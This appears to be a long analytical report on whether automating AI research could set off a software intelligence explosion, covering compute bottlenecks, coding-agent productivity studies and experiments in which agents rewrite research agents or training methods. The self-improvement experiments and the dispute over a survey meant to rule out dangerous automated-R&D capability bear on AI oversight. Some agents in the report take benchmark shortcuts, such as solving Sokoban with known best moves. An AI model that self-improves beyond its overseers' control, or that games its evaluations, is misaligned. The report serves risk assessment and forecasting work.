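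Let research labour *L* and experimental compute *K* both start at 1. In an equal-weight Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of 1, research effort is the square root of *L* × *K*. Multiplying labour by 1,000 while compute stays fixed then multiplies effort by about 32. If compute is a strict bottleneck, with an elasticity of 0, effort equals the smaller of *L* and *K*, so the extra labour adds nothing.

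Tom Davidson's forum post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a case between these two, in which labour and compute are mild complements with an elasticity of about 0.83.

| Labour, with compute fixed | Cobb-Douglas | Mild complements | Strict bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1 |
| 1,000 times as much | 32 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 1,000 | 24 | 1 |
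| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 1 |

If labour and compute are mild complements, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. That limit rules out endless acceleration but allows a one-time speed-up to a year of software progress every twelve days. Davidson came to think that even this formula might be too pessimistic after a commenter pointed out that the ratio of labour to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this argument less convincing if research needs experiments nearly as large as the leading training runs, not just compute in general.

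The condition for a fully automated laboratory, a return to research above 1, assumed that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Under a Cobb-Douglas function, effort grows more slowly than that. Ho and Whitfill put the weight on compute at about two-thirds, based on the share of research money that companies spend on chips. Doubling the AI workforce would then raise effort by only 26 per cent, and the return to research would have to exceed 3. Equivalently, multiplying their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 by the remaining one-third weight on researchers gives 0.4 to 0.6, which is below 1, so the loop fades.

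### What past spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, pay, chip rental prices and training compute. Computing has become much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by buying a lot more of it per researcher, the two are probably substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above the threshold of 1 for substitutes.

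They then changed one assumption and counted only experiments close to the size of a company's leading models, since these may be the ones that matter. A laboratory whose research chips can do 100 units of calculation, and whose biggest training run takes 10, can run ten full-sized experiments. If both figures grow tenfold, it can still run only ten. With experiments counted this way, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for a strict bottleneck. In that case, a software explosion would require past discoveries to make new ones so much easier that human researchers could set it off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

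The two versions use the same spending data but disagree because one uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell, and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose. Experiments got more expensive because frontier runs grew faster than the price of computing fell. Companies spent a rising share of their money on compute throughout. If the relevant price was falling, they were substituting compute for other inputs, but if it was rising, they probably couldn't do without it.

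Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, even though the second version focuses on that input. In the first version, calculating chip prices differently lowers the estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly on the side of complements. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

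Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments on research itself. One such experiment would randomise compute budgets, which Cunningham and colleagues were still asking companies to try in September 2026. A company could also test how many algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Ho and Whitfill concede that a full-scale test requires enough chips for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

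### Getting more from the same chips

The closest thing to such a test covers the choice of experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data, with 40 hours on a single H100 chip for each attempt. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (range 1.15 to 4.37).

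If that carried over to a whole laboratory, it would be like having 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, or 16-fold a year, far faster than the stock of AI chips has grown. Most of that growth was models catching up with human researchers, and a laboratory gains only when a model chooses better than its own researchers do. Models have also improved much more slowly at finding better solutions than at reaching good ones quickly. The quality of the final result after 40 hours has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration.

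The tasks also suit the models, because they fit on one chip and produce quick, clean scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The test would also miss any difficulty that appears only in very large training runs.

An agent that designs experiments badly can waste extra computing power. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight agent-run research projects on eight H100s in place of weaker cards. An automated reviewer's average score for the resulting papers fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study attributes the lack of improvement to the agent's experiment design. This result tells us more about that agent than about research in general, and it doesn't show that a researcher who designs experiments well can manage without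 more compute.

Another reply is that researchers can use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research might improve the extrapolations. But they acknowledge that experiments that use little compute may reveal little about what works at the frontier.

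The history of pretraining gives some reason to worry. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. The researchers swapped components of a small modern Transformer for older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, all the improvements they tested produced less than a tenfold gain at that size.

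Most of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs get bigger. The Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design was about eightfold at one level of performance and 29-fold at a more demanding one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage of roughly 350-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text multiplies the gain by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.

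A laboratory that could run only small tests might therefore discard an idea as important as the Transformer, because its advantage would look modest. It might also overrate the ideas it kept. Multiplying the gains from separate tests gave a predicted 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the ideas combined gave only a 7.9-fold improvement, so ideas have to be tested together to learn how well they combine.

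This doesn't refute the case for small experiments, because Gundlach and colleagues' own models were tiny, with fewer than 30 million parameters. They detected the Transformer's growing advantage by training several sizes and comparing the slopes. Testing an idea at several sizes may therefore reveal a scale-dependent gain that a single-size test can miss, without using much compute. The 350-fold figure is also a long extrapolation, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. The study ends in 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

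Agents can also do more with the same chips by improving the code that runs on them. OpenAI says its model GPT-5.6 Sol made several efficiency gains autonomously. If each experiment needs half as much computing power, the same chips can run twice as many. Better software then increases the number of experiments along with the number of AI researchers, so the loop can continue even if the two are strict complements. But this works only while useful experiments stay the same size. If a company uses the savings to build more powerful models, and its experiments have to grow with them, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

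### How laboratories divide their chips

Epoch AI estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments in 2024. It started with about $5 billion of spending on R&D compute, a figure implied by press reports of the company's finances, and subtracted around $500 million, the estimated cost of the final training runs behind released models. The remainder includes spending on synthetic data and on models that OpenAI never released, so experiments themselves received less than 90 per cent.

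Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. All these figures are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation itself, because they leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

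The division also changes from year to year. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, OpenAI's spending on R&D compute was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for its flagship model shrank. OpenAI could therefore run far more experiments relative to the size of that final run than it could the year before. This casts doubt on Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, which depends on a constant ratio.

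Agents now compete with experiments for the same chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that agents' share of the company's research compute grew 100-fold in six months, but OpenAI did not publish the level. The share must have started at 1 per cent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. A rise from 0.01 to 1 per cent would have had little effect on experiments, while a rise from 0.5 to 50 per cent would have taken about half the capacity available for other research. OpenAI cautions that such adoption figures do not measure research progress on their own.

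### Whether the supply of chips will keep growing

METR found that faster growth in compute did not cause Anthropic's recent speed-up, but slower growth could still hold back the next one. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than in an earlier surge. The total stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If sales keep growing about 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to that rate.

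A single company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Leading laboratories probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, so they can expand for a while by taking a larger share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that continued scaling after that would require the world's total to grow faster. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and accelerating it further would require dramatic economic changes.

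Data centres also need electricity and land. Cunningham and colleagues list power among the possible constraints, and cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion, less than a tenth of one year's capital spending at the current rate. Opposition has therefore not yet reduced total spending much, though it could have a larger effect if it spreads.

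Better models bring in more revenue, which can pay for more chips, so the next model improves even if nobody has a new idea. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for this case that adds the strength of this revenue loop to that of the software loop. They have not estimated the revenue loop's strength, but their other figures allow a rough calculation. The software loop came to a little under 0.6, so the revenue loop would have to supply about 0.4 to bring the total to 1. If training compute grew at the same rate as revenue, each extra ECI point would need to raise revenue by about 6 per cent.

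AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year. With models improving by 16 ECI points a year, revenue grows 7 per cent per point, just enough for progress to accelerate. This calculation overstates the loop's strength, because revenue also rises when more customers adopt existing models. It also assumes that suppliers can deliver whatever the company can pay for. But it leaves out the extra chips for experiments, which would strengthen the loop. In any case, this loop is slow because it depends on construction and chip manufacturing.

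Investors have paid for much of the expansion so far. Epoch AI cites projections from late 2025 that Anthropic would bring in $4.5 billion of revenue that year and spend about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion on training models. Such a company can buy chips before it has the sales to pay for them, but only while investors expect those sales to come. The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026 makes new money more expensive to raise. If funding runs out before revenue covers costs, a laboratory will have to buy fewer chips even if its models are still improving.

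## Whether faster coding means faster research

AI research needs people's work as well as chips, and coding agents have changed that work more than anything else in the laboratory. An engineer who used to finish one training script a week may now finish eight. Research speeds up only if the agent saves her time, she uses that time for something valuable, and the laboratory is short of that kind of work rather than chips or good ideas.

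### How much code agents write

Laboratories publish many figures about code, which is easy to count. Claude's share of the code accepted into Anthropic's codebase had risen to more than 80 per cent by May 2026, from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. At Google, AI generated 75 per cent of new code in April 2026, up from 50 per cent in autumn 2025 and 25 per cent in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* notes that human developers review that code.

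A high share of agent-written code does not show that anyone works faster. If agents write three-quarters of the code and the total amount stays the same, engineers type less but may spend the saved time checking what the agents wrote.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If Claude wrote only 80 per cent of that code, the other fifth would be 1.6 times as much as engineers wrote in total in 2024, which seems implausible. Anthropic explains that the other fifth includes automatically generated files and code by Claude that was not recorded as Claude's, so Claude's true share is probably higher. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

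OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent running time for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) described this as more than three days of "research output" for every human day. But the figure measures running time rather than output, so an agent that spends eight hours failing to fix a bug still adds a full workday.

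Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by use of agents, used around $150 of model time a day at public prices until some time in July, and more than $600 by late August. His best guess is that usage rose because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably found the new model worth using, but spending is also an input to research and doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

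### METR's 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a METR study, tested whether AI tools saved developers time. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI on each task, with equal odds. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not make AI look better by splitting the work into smaller pieces. When allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

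Tasks took the developers 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and those in machine learning 38 per cent.

Screen recordings showed that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to clean up its code. When AI was allowed, they also produced 47 per cent more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so counting lines would have suggested that AI was making them more productive.

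The measured slowdown is now out of date. The models in the trial were far weaker than today's, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that the result might not apply to newer models, new projects or code that developers did not know well. The gap between what the developers believed and what the trial measured is more relevant today, because they were experienced people judging their own work and were still wrong by about 40 percentage points.

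### Why METR could not repeat it

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now cut task time by 18 per cent for the returning developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. The ranges ran from a 38 per cent decrease in task time to a 9 per cent increase for the returning developers, and from a 15 per cent decrease to a 9 per cent increase for the new ones, so both results are consistent with AI having no effect.

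METR also thought its data had become unreliable, because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed said they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without.

Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes two hours with AI and twenty without. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 38, a saving of 32 per cent. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

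METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Some developers left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and some could not say how long a task had taken because they did other work while the agent ran. METR concluded that developers were probably getting more from AI than in early 2025 and that its estimates were probably too low, but it could not say by how much.

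The refusals are good evidence that developers valued the tools, but they are not proof of a large benefit. The developers in the first trial had also believed in a benefit that the measurements did not show.

### What happens to the extra code

Researchers who use company records don't have to persuade people to work without AI. Many companies count pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer proposes and colleagues review before merging. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft in early 2026. Those who adopted coding agents merged roughly 24 per cent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted for all four months of the study. These engineers already had older AI tools in their code editors, so the total effect of AI could be larger.

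A longer study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), found a bigger increase. It followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company whose technical chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company came close to the target after ten months. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept growing with experience, to about 1.5 times the earlier level. Developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact effect remains uncertain. The gain was largest in newer code and barely visible in old code, which fits the slowdown METR had found on mature projects.

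The extra code had to be reviewed, and each reviewer's load doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. But the share of changes that the company had to undo or repair did not rise. He and colleagues therefore found a real rise in output and no measurable loss of quality, although more of the checking now depends on software. If the company had kept human approval as a strict requirement, much of the extra code might have been left waiting for review.

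### When coding is 40 per cent of the job

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 16 on code and 24 on reading, planning, meetings and interpreting results. An agent makes her coding ten times as fast and helps with nothing else. By Amdahl's law, the same work takes 25.6 hours (1.6 of coding and 24 of everything else), so she works about 1.6 times as fast.

But she will use the hours she saves to do more work, and the gain depends on how useful extra code is when her other work has not grown as much. Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, as they do for labour and chips. The table assumes that she divides her 40 hours in the most productive way.

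| How well extra code makes up for other work | Hours of coding a week | Code written | Value produced | Apparent speed-up on the new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (elasticity 0) | 2.5 | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Poorly (0.5) | 7 | 4.4 times | 1.9 times | 2.6 times |
| Moderately (1) | 16 | 10 times | 2.5 times | 4.6 times |
| Well (2) | 35 | 22 times | 4.6 times | 8.8 times |

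If every piece of code needs its share of planning and interpretation, she spends most of the time she saves on those and gets 1.6 times as much done. In the third row, she keeps her old timetable, writes ten times as much code and produces 2.5 times as much value. That week's work would have taken her 184 hours by hand, so she could truthfully say that AI made her 4.6 times as fast.

The last column is an overestimate because she would never have written all that code by hand. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift: on the tasks people did before AI, in the value of their work, and on the tasks they do now. The uplift in value lies between the other two, provided people divide their time sensibly. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for jobs that people take on only because AI has reduced the work involved.

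Some of these tasks are worth doing. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software, reducing one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic got more reliable software, but it did not save four years of work, because no one was going to spend that long on it.

A METR researcher used an AI judge to estimate the time saved in 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of METR's own staff. The judge estimated how long each finished piece of work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In February, METR (2026) reported time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on these tasks, but treated them as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity because some of the work would not have been done without AI. Staff checked eight of one person's pull requests by hand and found that three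 and a half would not have existed without AI. Those accounted for about 47 per cent of the estimated manual working time.

The person with the largest saving usually ran more than two agents at once. METR's first trial timed tasks separately, so it may have missed some of the benefit of working this way.

### Asking people about speed and value

METR then surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The survey ran from February to April 2026, and METR published the results in May. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported smaller gains in value, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times across three questions.

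On one of the value questions, respondents put their uplift at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. They recalled an increase of about 50% over the first year and expected 25% over the second.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged themselves in the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident both were exaggerating. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is also far from random.

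METR's distinction also applies to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded Cadillac tasks. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys still had their new tasks in mind. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than the staff.

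METR has criticised a different Anthropic survey in more detail. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and relied on their answers to argue that the model was not close to automating research. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who thought the chance was 45 per cent would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero.

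Five of the 16 did not initially choose the lowest answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their views, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. But one participant had never answered the question directly, and METR objected to counting that as a no. Employees also read in the survey's heading that it would help rule out a dangerous level of capability, which may have encouraged low answers. METR agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests.

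The two surveys may therefore be biased in opposite directions. Employees may overstate how much AI helps them when they compare doing today's tasks with AI to doing them by hand, and may understate what a model can do when their company is trying to rule something out.

### What an eightfold rise in code implies

Code output can at least be counted. In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that if the code is as good as it used to be, Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines of code implies that its researchers' output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

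Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time on code before AI and that AI helps only with code. With an elasticity of 1, output rises by the square root of the rise in code, so 8 times as much code gives about 2.8 times as much output.

The elasticity is unknown, but it hardly changes the estimated gain in output. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers will shift their time away from coding, as in the second row of the table. Agents would then have to make coding about 23 times as fast for researchers to produce eight times as much code, and the time this freed would raise their output 2.75-fold. If code is a good substitute, researchers will spend most of the week on it, so coding needs to be only about five times as fast, and their output rises 2.9-fold. If code could not replace other work at all, an eightfold rise in code would be impossible, because even instant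 coding could at most double the amount produced.

All of this depends on researchers dividing their time well. A commenter on Kwa's post pointed out that the last step assumes no code is wasted. People can write any amount of code if nobody needs to do anything with it, and Kwa accepts that they may write some of it because working with agents is fun. His examples of barely useful code at METR include a program that draws all the dependencies between a project's tasks.

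AI may also write more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers' finished work had 1.2 to 2.6 times as many added lines when they could use AI. Kwa's middle estimate of this factor at Anthropic is 1.83, which would reduce the eightfold rise to 4.4-fold. When he also allows for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, he estimates that researchers' output is 1.8 to 2.1 times its old level.

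Longer code probably does not explain the whole increase. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of this period, and Kwa doubts that newer models write much wordier code.

He is less certain that coding took half of researchers' time. If it took 40 per cent, the estimate falls from 2.8 to 2.3, and if it took a third, the estimate is exactly 2. With coding at 40 per cent and Kwa's correction for longer code, the simple formula gives 1.8. "More than double" is therefore plausible but not a firm minimum. But AI surely helps with some tasks besides coding, which would raise the estimate. Kwa's own best guess is about 2.5.

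### From researchers' output to compounding

AI progress speeds up by less than researchers' output does, because experiments still need chips. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the speed of progress rises with labour to the power of 0.55 when compute is fixed. If researchers get 2.5 times as much done, progress becomes about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed would take an uplift of about 3.5 times. This would reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April that its speedup from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling. By the same formula, a staff-reported uplift of about 12 times would make progress almost four times as fast, but only if all of that uplift were a gain in value.

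In OpenAI's data, the effect of agents is hard to separate from the effect of chips. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, as researchers used agents more, but the company's computing power had also grown a great deal and would have allowed more experiments anyway. Agents have more clearly removed one bottleneck, the need for help with broken experiments. Fewer researchers now ask colleagues for this help, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions. But high-level planning accounts for very little of what the agents write, and researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks.

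Cunningham and colleagues calibrated the feedback loop with Anthropic's fourfold uplift and got a strength of a little under 0.6, below the threshold of 1. Using Kwa's figure of 2.5 instead lowers the gain per ECI point to about 6 per cent and the strength to about 0.4.

The recent gain may be larger than the average. Anthropic's code per person rose 3.2-fold between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, so by the square-root rule, researchers' output grew about 1.8-fold. If models improved by eight ECI points in that half-year, in line with the earlier trend, output grew about 7.5 per cent per point. That is half of the 15 per cent needed if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, but just enough if it grows tenfold a year. Uplift data alone cannot show which case is true, even if every line of code is as useful as Kwa assumes.

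Uplift also measures only how much AI helps a person. METR notes that even a perfect survey about the value of people's work would miss research that AI does by itself and gains from reorganising a company around AI. If agents began to lead research projects, a laboratory's models could improve faster and faster while its staff reported no further uplift.

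## Whether agents can improve AI systems on their own

An agent working alone overnight might make a training program 10 per cent faster. The improvement is more useful if it also helps with larger models or with tasks the agent never worked on. But finding it does not make the agent itself any better at research. For gains to compound, each new agent has to be better than the last at finding improvements, and by enough to make up for the easy ones having already been found.

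Several experiments have shown that agents can improve AI systems and that some of the improvements last. There is much less evidence on whether an improved agent is also better at making further improvements.

### A loop that edits one file

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program autoresearch, from early 2026, is a simple example of how such systems work. It gives a coding agent about 630 lines of code that train a small language model on one chip. The agent then repeats four steps:

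1. It edits the code. It can change almost anything, including the model's size and the way it learns.
2. It trains a model for exactly five minutes.
3. It measures how well the model predicts text, using a test that it may not alter.
4. It keeps the edit if the score has improved, and otherwise restores the old version.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 a night, according to techntrek (2026). In one run of 126 experiments, the model's prediction error fell by 2.8 per cent. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that the biggest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment.

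Karpathy also ran the loop for two days. Verdent reports that the agent tried 700 changes and kept 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* notes that the agent found these changes on a small model and they still worked on one with twice as many layers. They may not carry over to other hardware, because the five-minute limit favours changes that suit the chip in use.

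By its 700th experiment, the agent had a longer record of what had worked, but the agent itself had not improved. It also may not have been doing much research. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled comparison in which autoresearch's edits behaved like hyperparameter search, which means trying different numerical settings. Older programs built for hyperparameter search did it better.

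### An agent that rewrites a research agent

Decades ago, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely practical. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a 2025 system that replaced the proofs with tests. It kept an archive of coding agents that edited their own code, and used their scores on programming tasks to help choose which edits to build on.

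The company Weco AI has since applied the idea to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE², which has one loop inside another. In the inner loop, a research agent works much as autoresearch does, trying changes to a piece of code until it has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent edits the research agent's code, runs the new version on a set of AI research tasks, and keeps the edit only if the results beat the best so far. The edits change the harness, the software around a language model that controls what the model reads and what it tries next, but not the model itself.

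The outer loop ran for eight days without human help. It proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the research agent's average score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. In two further runs, the loop kept two and four rewrites.

Among 99 candidates, some will look better by luck. If scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best of 99 rewrites that had no real effect would typically beat the original by about 0.025, a third of the gain Weco measured. Srikanth and colleagues therefore compared the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites.

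| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench, contest rating) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Machine-learning contests (MLE-Bench, average percentile) | 68 | 72 | 71 |
| Machine-learning research code (FML-Bench, improvement) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Weather model (WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill) | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

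The final agent beat the starting agent on all four tests, including weather modelling, which was unlike any of the selection tasks, so the improvements lasted. Its advantage over the human-built agent is less clear. On the two machine-learning benchmarks, its lead is within the margin of error. On the programming contests, the human-built agent did no better than the stripped-down agent that AIDE² started from, so beating it there is not much of an achievement. The weather result is based on three runs of a single task.

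Most of the retained rewrites look like sensible engineering. The starting agent always refined its best solution so far and gave the model its entire history at every step. The final agent switches between five strategies, which makes it less likely to get stuck, and gives the model a short summary of its history. The summaries made prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks, so the same money could pay for more attempts. However, one added rule never changed a decision.

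Weco's human-built agent, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, proposed all 99 rewrites. The improved agents never took over proposing rewrites, so the eight-day run could not show gains compounding. The run also depended on the same two years of human work that it was competing against. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) defines self-improvement as requiring the same agent to do the tasks and the rewriting, and by that definition Weco's run was one agent improving another.

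Srikanth and colleagues tested compounding separately, in what they call an ignition test. The best agent from the first half of the run proposed the rewrites in three new runs, and the human-built agent proposed them in three others. All six runs started from the same research agent, so neither agent had easier improvements left to find. After 50 rewrites, the average scores were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 rewrites, and the human-built one after about 40. That difference would matter a great deal if it held up, but with only three runs each, Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say a decisive test would cost too much.

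Even an agent that passed the ignition test might soon run out of improvements if its language model never changed. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argue that rewriting the code around a fixed model eventually stops producing gains. They have proposed an experiment to test this but have not run it. Running more agents helps little if they all fail on the same tasks. In the paper's tests, most of a group of 30 agents from one model family failed on 23 of 55 tasks.

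AIDE² offers a small hint of such a limit. With Anthropic's much stronger model Fable 5, the final harness still helped on the programming contests but made no measurable difference on the machine-learning contests. A laboratory could raise that limit by training a better model, but that can take months, whereas AIDE² completed a rewrite about every two hours.

### Changing how a model learns

A better harness helps the agent that uses it, but a better training algorithm can help every model a laboratory trains afterwards, including the one inside the next agent. Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench to test whether agents can design such algorithms. It gives every agent identical copies of ten research codebases, each containing a working method for training or modifying a model.

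An agent gets four hours on one Nvidia B300 chip to improve the method, and it can try out ideas with a quick test. Chi and colleagues then run the agent's code from scratch for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator the agent could not use.

Six systems made 290 attempts in total, at various settings for how long the model reasons. In 124 attempts (43 per cent), the agent produced something worse than the original or no working model. The average score was 0.166, on a scale where the original method scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The best system, which used Anthropic's Opus 5, averaged 0.250.

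The scale may understate the agents' ability, because a perfect score is often impossible. On one task, a perfect score would require a model that predicts every word of a text with certainty. Chi and colleagues also had no human researchers attempt the tasks, so we don't know what a good score for four hours' work would be.

Chi and colleagues could classify the changes made in 263 submissions. Of these, 141 affected only how the training ran, such as its length, its numerical settings or which saved version of the model to keep. The other 122 changed something about how the model learns, such as its training data or the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. These averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. Stronger systems attempted such changes more often, which explains part of the gap. Longer reasoning also led agents to change how the model learns more often,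 from 8 per cent of submissions at the lowest reasoning setting to 64 per cent at the highest.

Some of the biggest gains would be of little use for training the next agent. When the task was to train a model to play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, several agents got perfect or nearly perfect results by replacing the original reinforcement learning with training on the best moves. This method works only where a program can already find the best move. On a more ordinary task, fine-tuning a model to write code, only two of the 29 attempts scored above the original method.

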